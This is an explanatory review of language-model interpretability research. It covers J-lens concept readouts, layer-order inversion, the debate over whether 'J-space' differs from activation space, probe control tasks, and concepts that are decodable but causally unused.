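### When later steps appear first

Liu and colleagues found that for longer chains of facts, the unstated facts often don't become readable in the order expected if the model works through the question one step at a time. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions that need two to four facts, and kept those where GPT-J-6B or Llama3-8B answered both the whole question and each separate step correctly. They read the activations with Patchscopes, which has the model describe them in words.

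They compared the layer at which the first unstated fact became readable, at the last word of the question's subject, with the layer at which the answer became readable at the end of the question. For Llama3-8B, the average layers were:

| Facts needed | First unstated fact | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues found that when a question required two facts, the intermediate step became readable in an earlier layer than the answer, as expected. With four facts, the answer became readable before the first intermediate step. They call this layer-order inversion, and it became more common as the number of facts grew.

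They suggest this happens because early layers recall many possibly relevant facts, at several positions at once, and attention in later layers selects from them. A fact from late in the chain can then be available, as a kind of early guess at the answer, before the model has identified the earlier facts. To test whether the early activations matter, they added noise to the subject of the question and copied individual activations from that run into a normal one. This lowered the probability of the correct answer, and they concluded that early recall influences which answer the model selects, especially in the weaker model and on longer chains.

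Liu and colleagues found no inversion on two-hop questions, so this result doesn't directly conflict with the swaps on those questions. Even when the answer can be read early, the model might still use the intermediate facts later to choose between several candidates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, but the inversion on four-fact questions in Llama3-8B remained after they filtered out unreliable readings.

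But the result does make the order of readings poor evidence by itself. If a lens shows "Japan" before "Tokyo", the model may have worked out one from the other, or it may have recalled both and become confident of them at different times. Liu and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues, who found that models could still answer some multi-step questions after the first fact was removed. The evidence is better for Gurnee and colleagues' calculation because they intervened on each number separately and found that each one mattered at a different depth. No one has yet reported a similar test for chains of three or four facts, where layer-order inversion is strongest.

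## The argument that intermediate concepts are nothing beyond the activation space

Someone could accept all the swap experiments and still object that the concepts reveal nothing new. A concept vector is a direction in activation space, and researchers already knew that a model computes its answers there. On this view, saying that a model reasons with "spider" is just another way of saying that it uses its activations.

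The argument has five steps:

1. At each layer, the J-lens has one vector per token in the vocabulary, which is more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. Together they span the whole residual stream.
2. Every activation is therefore a weighted sum of J-lens vectors.
3. So the model has no subspace set aside for concepts.
4. "Concept space" is then just another name for activation space.
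5. Reading concepts therefore reveals no separate channel of reasoning.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* itself contains the first premise, and the second follows by linear algebra. Let W be a matrix whose n rows are the J-lens vectors at one layer, each with d entries. If W has rank d, then every activation h has a list of weights c for which

Wᵀc = h

Because n is larger than d, each activation has infinitely many such lists. If there were 100,000 tokens and 10,000 dimensions, the lists for a single activation would form a family with 90,000 dimensions. One could write the activation in the spider prompt as a sum in which "spider" has a large positive weight, a negative weight or zero weight. The second premise is true, but because so many sums are possible, it doesn't show which concepts an activation contains.

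Similarly, if W has full rank, the complete J-lens readout of scores for all 100,000 tokens is normally enough to work out the activation, apart from its overall length. The readout is then the activation in different coordinates. Only the short list of top-scoring tokens amounts to a claim about what the model represents.

If the J-lens vectors spanned only 500 of the 10,000 dimensions, concepts would have a real subspace of their own, and researchers could delete those 500 dimensions and see what the model could do with the rest. Something similar happens in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found that a small fraction of the dimensions captures most of the variance among the J-lens vectors. But J-lens readings in those layers are mostly noise. In the middle layers, where the readings make sense, the vectors spread across most of the residual stream.

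### The objection in July 2026

Readers of the paper made this argument in an online discussion in July 2026. One of them thought the researchers had found a valuable new method for finding meaningful directions, especially those for concepts with a one-token name. But this reader thought the paper's title also implied a separation between two channels of information in the model, one resembling conscious thought and the other unconscious processing. In this reader's view, the results did not support such a separation because the J-space, as a linear space, is just the residual stream. It would have been surprising if the J-lens vectors had spanned less than the whole stream.

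The same reader pointed out that researchers already knew the residual stream holds directions that keep roughly the same meaning in different contexts, since steering would not work otherwise. Several people had assumed from its name that the J-space was a linear subspace. Another reader replied that mathematicians use "space" for many sets that are not linear.

This disagreement is partly about words. Nanda describes the paper's main finding as a "cognitive space" in which a model stores intermediate variables during a run. That claim doesn't require the variables to have their own subspace. Nanda already expected something like this, since a model that takes several steps in one run has to keep the intermediate results somewhere. Nanda sees the paper's contribution as the amount of evidence that such variables exist and that researchers can find many of them.

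### The informational version

A different version of the argument doesn't depend on how many vectors there are. Let H be all the activations at one layer, y the model's output and r(H) any readout. The later layers compute the output probabilities from H alone, so

P(y | H, r(H)) = P(y | H)

Anyone who knows the activations and can run the remaining layers learns nothing more about the output from hearing that the readout shows "spider". This may seem to show that the concept has no influence of its own.

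The fact that a concept adds no information beyond the full activation doesn't show that it has no effect on the output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and the later layers output 2a. One readout reports a and another reports b. Once both numbers are known, neither readout helps predict the output. But raising a by 1 raises the output by 2, while raising b has no effect. Testing whether a readout adds information therefore can't distinguish a quantity that controls the output from one that does nothing. Finding out whether a concept matters requires varying it, which is impossible while the whole activation is held fixed.

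The informational argument is correct about the readout itself, because the word "spider" on a researcher's screen is not part of the network and doesn't affect the answer. Anyone who claims that "spider" causes the answer has to mean something in the activation that the readout measures, such as the amount of the spider vector.

The argument also points to a difficulty with interventions. Changing the amount of "spider" requires changing the activation, and there are many ways to do that. Suppose the later layers output 2a + b instead. Raising a by 1 then raises the output by 2 if b stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if b falls by 2. The effect of changing a concept is well defined only once the researcher specifies what stays fixed. A coordinate swap keeps everything at right angles to the two concept vectors fixed, but a different pair of vectors for the same concepts would keep different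 things fixed.

A readout can also be useful even though it adds no information in this sense, because a person can understand the word "spider" but not ten thousand numbers. It is useful only if it is kept simple, since an unrestricted map could produce "spider" by working out the answer itself. Similarly, the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied could match almost any algorithm to a network.

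### How sparsity changes the argument

The main reply to the first version is that the J-space is not the span of the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues define it as the set of all sums

a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_k v_k

where v_1 to v_k are any k of the J-lens vectors and none of the weights a_i is negative. The nonnegative sums of one particular choice of k vectors form a cone, and the J-space is the union of the cones for all possible choices. The researchers usually set k to 25 or less, because they found that only about that many J-lens vectors are meaningfully active at once.

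The J-space component of an activation h is the point in this set nearest to h. The share of h that the J-space explains is

share = 1 − (distance from h to the J-space)² / ‖h‖²

The J-space is not a linear subspace, because it doesn't always contain the sum of two of its members. For example, a sum of 25 vectors about spiders plus a sum of 25 vectors about music generally needs 50 vectors. The J-space also generally doesn't contain the negatives of its members, as a linear subspace would.

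In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a cone built from 25 vectors has at most 25 dimensions. The number of such cones is enormous but finite, so together they have no volume, just as a finite number of lines cannot fill a room. Almost every point in activation space is therefore outside the J-space. Every point is still a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, but it is wrong to conclude from this that concept space and activation space are the same.

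#### An example in the plane

Take three vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart:

v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (−0.5, 0.866), v_3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

The three vectors span the plane, which has only two dimensions. With k = 1, the "J-space" consists of three rays from the origin. The unit vector at 30° is x = (0.866, 0.5). The nearest point to x on any of the rays is 0.866 v_1 = (0.866, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.5) with squared length 0.25. One vector therefore accounts for 75% of the squared length of x.

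With k = 2, the cones are the three wedges between neighbouring rays, and together they cover the plane. The vector x is now 1.155 v_1 + 0.577 v_2, with no remainder. The objection is right when k = 2, because the set is the whole space.

The example also shows that what counts as "outside the J-space" depends on k. With k = 1, the remainder (0, 0.5) counts as outside, but it points at 90°, only 30° from v_2, so v_2 explains 75% of it. An activation's remainder can therefore still contain much of what the J-lens reads.

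Adding vectors to the dictionary has a similar effect to raising k. With three more vectors at 60°, 180° and 300°, every point in the plane is within 30° of a dictionary vector, so a single vector can account for at least 75% of any point's squared length.

#### Why the comparison has to be a random dictionary

The share of x explained depends on both k and the size of the dictionary, so a figure such as 75% means little by itself. If we rotate the three original vectors together by a random angle, so that they have no relation to x, the best of them still explains 71% of x on average, only 4 points less than with the original dictionary.

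The same thing happens in many dimensions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a random vector explains on average 0.01% of another vector, so 16 random vectors picked in advance would explain about 0.16%. Searching 100,000 random vectors for the 16 that fit best would raise this to roughly a little over 2%, because the search finds the ones that happen to point the right way. A fair test of a dictionary of J-lens vectors therefore compares it with an equally large dictionary of random vectors, searched in the same way.

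Gurnee and colleagues use this comparison to decide how many J-lens vectors are active. They add vectors to the sum until the next one improves the fit less than a random dictionary would. The resulting count is close to zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and has a median of around 25 in the middle layers, though it varies with context. With that many vectors, the J-space explains at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what the random dictionary explains.

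Choosing k this way is not arbitrary, because the test finds the point at which the J-lens vectors stop fitting better than chance. But nothing in the model has to change at the 25th vector. The test also does not show what the model does with the 10%, since variance measures how large a component is, and later layers can depend heavily on a small one.

Rotating the J-lens vectors tests the objection more directly. If only the span mattered, rotating them all together would make no difference, since the rotated vectors span the same space and keep the same angles to one another. Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads that pass such vectors from one token position to another strongly and without mixing them up. The best 1% of heads for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both criteria than the best 1% for the rotated ones.

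These heads also affected behaviour. The model normally reported an injected concept in 54% of trials. Switching off the heads reduced this to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

Some of the difference follows from how J-lens vectors are defined. Each vector comes from the average sensitivity of the later layers, so we would expect those layers to respond to it more than to a rotated version. The result still shows that the network responds very differently to two sets of vectors with the same span, which an argument based only on the span can't explain.

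### Splitting a concept vector in two

If the model uses the sparse set, the part of a concept vector inside the J-space should have more effect than the part outside it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in two settings.

The first was verbal report. To make a vector for a concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the vector by a nonnegative sum of 16 J-lens vectors, using gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time. The sum was the J-space part, and the rest of the vector was the remainder. They swapped each part separately while the model was thinking of an item, such as a sport, that it was about to name.

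The second setting used the same 90 two-hop questions as the clamping test. Concept vectors were averaged over prompts, and the J-space part had 25 J-lens vectors.

| | Naming an item | Two-hop questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| A swap succeeds if | the new item is in the top five outputs | the new answer ranks first |
| Success with J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
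| Success with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder, J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

Both parts of each vector are weighted sums of J-lens vectors, like everything else in the residual stream. Lying in the span of the J-lens vectors therefore can't explain why the J-space part is so much more effective than the remainder.

The naming result is less informative than the two-hop result because one can object that J-lens vectors are built to make the model say particular words. That objection is weaker for two-hop questions, and the gap there is smaller, which suggests that some of the gap in naming comes from how the vectors are built.

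In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. Without rescaling, if the J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, the remainder would be almost four times as long, because √(93.5/6.5) is about 3.8. The experiment therefore shows that a change of a given size matters much more inside the J-space than outside it, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural size.

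Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern when they injected the parts and asked the model what it noticed. The model reported the J-space part nearly as often as it reported a pure J-lens vector. It seldom reported the remainder, even when the injection was several times stronger, so a weak signal alone doesn't explain the lack of reports.

Splitting the same concept vectors with a random dictionary would be a useful further control. The best-fitting random vectors would also capture a little of each concept, and that part might have some effect after rescaling. The difference between the two dictionaries would show how much of the effect depends on the J-lens vectors in particular.

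### An injection test with a natural language autoencoder

Viswanath (2026) ran a similar test on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, in *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*. The test also used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that describes an activation in sentences, to see whether the NLA could read a concept that the model didn't report.

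Viswanath made vectors for concepts such as "elephants", "secrecy" and "loneliness" and projected each one, at layer 53, onto the subspace spanned by the r strongest directions of the average Jacobian, rather than using the sparse split. The projection was the J part and the rest was the non-J part. The experiment therefore tests something close to the reserved subspace that the objection says doesn't exist.

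The result depended heavily on r. With r = 200 and six concepts, the model seemed more likely to detect the J part. With the same r and 16 concepts, it named the non-J part about half the time and never named the J part. Viswanath then tried a range of values for r. At r = 2,000, the model named the J part in 80% of trials and never named the non-J part, while the NLA named both every time. At higher values of r, the model named the J part less often.

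Viswanath explains the reversal by arguing that 200 directions leave most of the reportable content in the non-J part. This is the same problem as in the plane, where v_2 explained most of the remainder. The explanation is reasonable, but Viswanath chose 2,000 after seeing which value gave the cleanest separation. Choosing r on some concepts and testing it on others would show whether the separation is real.

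The variance shares provide little support for a boundary at 2,000 directions, because they are close to what a random subspace would give. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so a random 2,000-dimensional subspace would contain about 24% of a concept vector on average. Viswanath's Jacobian subspace contained about 30%. With 4,000 directions, the figures are 49% for a random subspace and 53% for the Jacobian one. Any case for the boundary therefore has to come from the model's behaviour.

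At r = 200, the J part had 6.1% of the variance. Viswanath treats this as a replication of the 6–7% found in Claude, but the two numbers measure different things. The 6.1% is the share of variance in a 200-dimensional subspace, while the Claude figure is the share explained by 16 vectors chosen separately for each concept.

Viswanath also combined the non-J part of one concept with the J part of another, for example "loneliness" with "justice". The model named a concept in three of 12 trials, each time the one in the J part. The NLA found both concepts in every trial. Naming the J-part concept all three times is suggestive, but it would happen one time in eight if the model were equally likely to name either concept.

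The non-J part did have an effect. When Viswanath injected it while the model read neutral text, the log-probability of the word for the concept rose by 13.7 to 21.1 nats on average, depending on the settings. An increase of 13.7 nats multiplies the probability by almost 900,000, though the probability may have been tiny to begin with. In these 32 trials, the model never named the concept when asked about an implanted thought.

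Viswanath interprets this as evidence that thoughts the model can't access are steering it. But the J-lens is supposed to find what a model is disposed to say, and here the part outside the lens's strongest directions made the model much more likely to say the word. The split therefore failed to separate what the model might say from everything else. Also, the model's denials may have come from how it was trained to answer questions about injected thoughts, not from a lack of access to the concept.

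The NLA's success is good evidence that the concept can still be decoded from the non-J part. Its output named no concept when nothing was injected or when the injected vector was random. However, its output included some made-up details, such as a reference to the Batman franchise when the injected concept was an emotion. The injections were all artificial, and Viswanath's preliminary attempt on a natural task was less successful. When the model had to track the length of a line of text, the NLA never gave the exact character count, which the J-lens does show in Claude.

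### Other explanations for the gap

The reader who made the objection in July 2026 also responded to the interventions. Edits to J-lens directions redirect some operations and not others. The reader thought this was worth knowing, but argued that it may only show which operations use concepts aligned with single tokens, or which operations have backups.

Alignment with tokens explains some of it. "Photosynthesis", for example, has no J-lens vector of its own, so the split would put much of its representation in the remainder however the model uses it. But template-lens swaps work for multi-token concepts, so a concept can be outside the J-space simply because it lacks a one-token name.

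Redundancy is harder to rule out. Suppose the model stores a country once along J-lens vectors and several more times in forms that vary with context. The researchers built their concept vectors by averaging over prompts, which would preserve the constant form and blur the others. Swapping the remainder would then change only a faint version of those other copies, so the swap's weak effect wouldn't show that those copies are unused.

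Clamping doesn't fully settle this, because the clamp also keeps the original country in the activation, where it competes with the new one. If later layers combined several copies of the country, holding one at its old value would also weaken the effect of changing the others. Separating these explanations would also require swapping the J-space part while holding the remainder fixed. If the effect fell just as sharply, the J-space part would look like one copy among several.

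#### Features that outperform the J-lens vectors

Even if some sparse set of directions is special, the J-lens vectors may not be the right ones. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of its output with the size for a random direction. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large. The directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write produced outputs about as large as random directions did.

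They then did the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder, ranked by how concentrated each feature's J-lens scores were on a few words. In the early middle layers, the top 1% of these features had a larger effect on the MLP than the J-lens vectors. The researchers take this as evidence that the J-lens only partially captures the model's real set of concepts, perhaps because it is limited to single tokens.

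Real activations contain many directions at once, and an MLP may respond differently to a single direction in isolation. Nanda is also unconvinced by some of the paper's finer claims about the structure of this space, though convinced that it exists. Nanda does not see the J-lens vectors as canonical and expects that sparse autoencoders or probes could find the same intermediate variables.

To compare dictionaries that approximate the same underlying set, Gurnee and colleagues propose treating two as close if they leave nearly the same error on the activations the model produces, even if they have no vectors in common. For example, one dictionary in the plane might have vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. If all the activations point at 30°, 150° or 270°, a single vector from either dictionary explains 75% of each. The two are identical by this measure, although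 they match every activation to a different vector. Similar error is therefore not enough to show that two tools identify the same concepts.

The sparse autoencoder also suggests what lies outside the J-space. At most about 15% of its features were aligned with the J-space, after the researchers excluded those that simply push the model towards its next word. Many of the least aligned features tracked details of form, such as the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. A model needs these details to write correct text, but it seldom needs to make them available to many different computations.

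### Which premises survive

The argument's claims about linear algebra are correct. In the layers where J-lens readings make sense, the vectors span essentially the whole residual stream, every activation is a weighted sum of them, and no linear subspace is reserved for concepts. Gurnee and colleagues accept these claims. The J-space is not a separate region that researchers could cut out cleanly. The smooth dependence on k and r suggests that even the sparse set has no sharp boundary.

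Under the sparse definition, concept space is only a thin set of cones within activation space, as long as k is far below the number of dimensions, so the two are not the same. This is a weak reply by itself, because a random dictionary would also define such a set. The stronger evidence is that the network responds differently to a rotated dictionary, and that a part with 10–15% of a concept's variance redirects two-hop answers about twice as often as the rest.

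There is "no separate channel of reasoning" if a channel means a separate set of connections, because all the layers read from and write to the same residual stream. If a channel can also mean a privileged set of concepts within that stream, the evidence that one exists is moderately good in Claude and much weaker in Llama, where the only test depended on a cut-off chosen afterwards.

A concept can still be a step. When a computer works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it keeps the 21 in the same memory as everything else, and the 21 is still a step because the next operation uses it. The same is true of "spider", whether or not the part of the activation that represents it belongs to a special set.

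## Concepts that can be read but do no work

Researchers have also found many concepts that a readout recovers from the activations but that don't seem to affect the model's answer.

### Why an unused concept can be readable

Often the concept can be computed from the input, and the probe, not the model, computes it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from an activation that preserves everything in the input. High accuracy then shows only that the model hasn't discarded the input.

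A concept the model doesn't use can also be correlated with one it does. *Decodability is Not Causality* tests a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. It breaks the probe's direction down into sparse-autoencoder features and removes different groups of them from the model. Removing a group chosen partly by feature activity changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features most aligned with the probe. The probe's direction alone was therefore a poor guide to what the model was using.

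Finally, a network can make a quantity readable by accident. Suppose it receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and a probe has to tell whether they differ. No weighted sum of x and y can do this. But if one hidden unit happens to compute max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, the probe can use

x + y − 2 max(0, x + y − 1)

A wide layer has thousands of units, which compute many different functions of the input even when their weights are random. Weighted sums of these units can approximate many quantities that play no part in the network's answer. One example is a value that is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match, in a network that never compares them.

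### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might be tag 12 wherever it appeared. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

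| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe did just as well on the real task, though it was much less able to memorise.

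Control tasks can also change the conclusion about where a model represents something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer just because individual words are easier to recognise there.

This result also suggests a problem with the method, because performance on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. If it depended on the probe alone, the probe should be able to learn the random labels whatever activations it received. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection. Its new type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite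 way. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning sign but not a clean measure of the probe's own contribution.

A control task also has to allow the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which ones would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, so they must have used something besides position.

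Passing a shuffled-label control shows only that a concept can be decoded. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that decode parity (whether a count is odd or even) with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50%. Memorisation can't explain this result, but the result doesn't show that the networks use the directions the probes found.

Wang and colleagues tracked two small language models during training, measuring selectivity and how sensitive each model's prediction error was to a concept's directions. For several concepts, selectivity rose and levelled off, but the share of the sensitivity along the concept's directions peaked and then fell. A concept can evidently stay readable while the model's predictions become less sensitive to it.

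### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has similar false positives. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs of whether each review was positive. Several directions in its activations correlated with the answer at the 5% significance threshold, which about one in 20 tests on pure noise would pass. A probe also predicted the answer better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the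 correlations, but it doesn't help when a probe scores well above chance on an untrained network.

Their remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Méloux and colleagues applied this to three kinds of concept, with 100 random networks for each:

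| Concept | Trained model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer was far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | The last layers were clearly better, but the input embeddings already contained much of the information |

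The random networks did well because they still pass on information about which words they received. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and a probe can learn this even if the layers in between contribute nothing. This probe's accuracy can't separate what BERT computed from what was already in the words, so the first result doesn't show that BERT lacks a concept of sentiment. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about part of speech.

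The J-lens needs no labels, but looking for "spider" among the top words at many layers still involves many comparisons. A simple check would be to count how often "spider" turns up for prompts unrelated to spiders.

### Quantities that never reach the answer

Arithmetic is a good test case because researchers can write down the intermediate steps in advance. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat trained small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

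⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For example, when N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, the answer is 3. Dividing 500 by 7² = 49 gives about 10.2, which rounds down to 10, and dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. This is the digit for 7² in 1313, which is 500 in base 7.

Three 10-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B they had not seen in training. Darade and Thorat then trained linear probes to predict each quantity in the formula, and scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. At the token for D, the probes recovered B^D perfectly (1.00) and the quotient N / B^D almost perfectly (0.96). They recovered the final answer late in the network, at the positions that produce the output (0.94). Predicting the same quantities directly from N, B and D gave only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotient, so the probes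 were not relying on the inputs alone. The network appeared to work through the formula at the D token and pass the result to the output.

The same probes sometimes did nearly as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, which was a reason for doubt. For the quotient at the D token, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score.

Darade and Thorat tested whether the network uses the quotient stored at the D token by letting the output positions read that token from a second prompt, while the rest of the run stayed the same. If the output positions used the quotient, a second prompt with a different N should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did one with a different B. When only D differed, the network gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore take the value of D from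 this token and do not use the quotient stored there.

The output positions also get information from the D token early. Blocking their attention to it in layers 4 to 9 hardly affected accuracy, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to about 35%. In a search for the most important connections, N, B and D reached the output by mostly separate paths, and about a fifth of the candidate connections were enough for 93.4% accuracy.

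The network could still be using the formula, because the output positions could compute their own quotient from the three inputs. Darade and Thorat have not worked out what happens there. They suggest that the unused quotient may be a side effect of transformers applying the same weights at every position, so that operations that help combine N, B and D at the output also run at the D token, where their result is not used.

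Huang and Chang's counting network contains readable but inactive information even in the position that produces its answer. This extra position, called the CLS token, gathers information about the whole image. By the middle layers, a probe can read the number of shapes from the token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing its activation with one from an image with a different count changes the answer only when the replacement is made in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the shapes in the middle layers, which would override the replacement.

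The timing is reversed at the shape tokens, which affect the answer in the middle layers, although probes read the count from them most accurately in the final ones. Someone who used probe accuracy to decide where the network counts would choose the wrong layers for both kinds of token.

### Influence that a readout misses

Huang and Chang's experiments with more shapes suggest why their probes missed the influence of the middle-layer activations. When the researchers copied the activation at a rectangle from an image with three shapes into an image with the rectangle alone, the network's answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. An activation from an image with four shapes had the same effect. The activation may therefore contain something like "there are other shapes here" instead of a number. The probe had to predict the exact count, so it may have scored poorly only because the researchers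 were looking for the wrong concept.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both text and images. They computed the difference between its average activations at text positions and at image positions, then removed this direction while the model answered text-only questions. Removing it at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5%, but accuracy rose by two points on logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. None of 100 random directions had a comparable effect.

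They then tested how well single directions could tell two tasks apart. One task is to decide whether a series of moves leads back to the start, and the other is to decide whether a logical expression is true. At layer 8, random directions distinguished the prompts with 82.5% accuracy on average. The direction with the large causal effect reached only 54.0%, barely better than guessing. The two tasks use very different words, so their activations differ along many directions, and a random direction usually picks up some of the difference. A researcher who searched for the direction that best separated the tasks would have missed the one with the large effect.

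The comparison is weaker evidence than the numbers make it look, because the probes and the intervention involved different tasks. Removing the direction hardly affected this model's performance on the navigation questions. There is also no particular reason to expect a direction that matters for questions about coloured objects to distinguish navigation from logic. A better test would be whether the direction encodes something the model needs for the questions that removing it does affect, such as an object's position.

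The same paper reports the opposite case in BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. A direction from its image-interpreting part separated spatial questions from the logic tasks used for comparison with about 73% accuracy, clearly better than random directions. Removing that direction had no selective effect on spatial questions. Removing up to 32 directions at a time never harmed performance on spatial questions more than on logic tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spatial information is mixed with information the model needs for other purposes.

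Zhang and colleagues also use probe results as evidence of why models fail. For the navigation questions, a probe predicted from the activations of the model Emu3 whether the moves ended ahead of the start or behind it. Its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Emu3 itself answered only 12–18% of the questions correctly, so they argue that it contains the information but fails to use it. But the probe was most accurate at the embedding layer, before the model has done any real computation, so it may have relied on cues in the prompt instead of a position that Emu3 had computed.

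### Concepts that matter for one question and not another

The examples so far come from probes or from directions that researchers constructed for a particular comparison. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens concepts can be idle too. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named, and set it four kinds of task. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens during all four. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

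| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

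Across eight passages in various languages, the model's answers on the first two kinds of task followed the swap on nearly every trial, while the swap had little effect on continuation or on detecting a language switch. In the last row, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. If the model detected the switch by comparing that sentence with the swapped-in concept, the two should have matched and the answer should have changed to "No".

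"Spanish" appeared in the lens readings at similar rates in every task, so a person could not have told from the readings alone that it mattered for naming an author but not for writing the next sentence.

However, the swap changed only the question's tokens. When the model continued the passage, it could still have taken the language from the passage, where "Spanish" was intact. The experiment is good evidence that continuation doesn't depend on the concept at the question's tokens, but it doesn't show whether the concept plays a part within the passage.

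A second route to the same output could also hide a concept's role. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When X is 1, setting A to 0 changes nothing because B is still 1, so A looks unused. But when X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1. Whether an intervention reveals A's role therefore depends on which change the researcher makes. The model could similarly have both a "Spanish" concept and a more direct association between Spanish words and the words that tend to follow them, with either one enough to keep it writing in Spanish.

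This is less of a worry for the arithmetic networks. Darade and Thorat replaced the information at the D token with values from many different prompts, and the answer never changed unless D did. If the quotient had been one of two copies that the network relied on, some of the replacements that kept D the same should have changed the answer.

#### Whether an idle concept has a use elsewhere

A concept with no role in one task may still be there for another. On Nanda's account, models look up facts about Michael Jordan before it is clear which will matter, and they could represent a passage's language, such as "Spanish", for the same reason. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) raises a related possibility for stories. If a readout finds a future event in a model's activations, the model may be anticipating the event, or the same information may help it predict the current words.

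But the model doesn't prepare every concept this way. Gurnee and colleagues also gave passages with fixed-width lines to Sonnet 4.5. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed its answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the model normally answered "F", but after the swap it answered "S".

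The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines, as expected, since there were no numbers there to swap. The absence of numbers is more informative than this result, because the model needs some measure of length to break its lines correctly and so must be using one that the lens doesn't show. A lens reading of the continuation task would therefore include "Spanish", which the model may not need there, and omit line length, which it does need.

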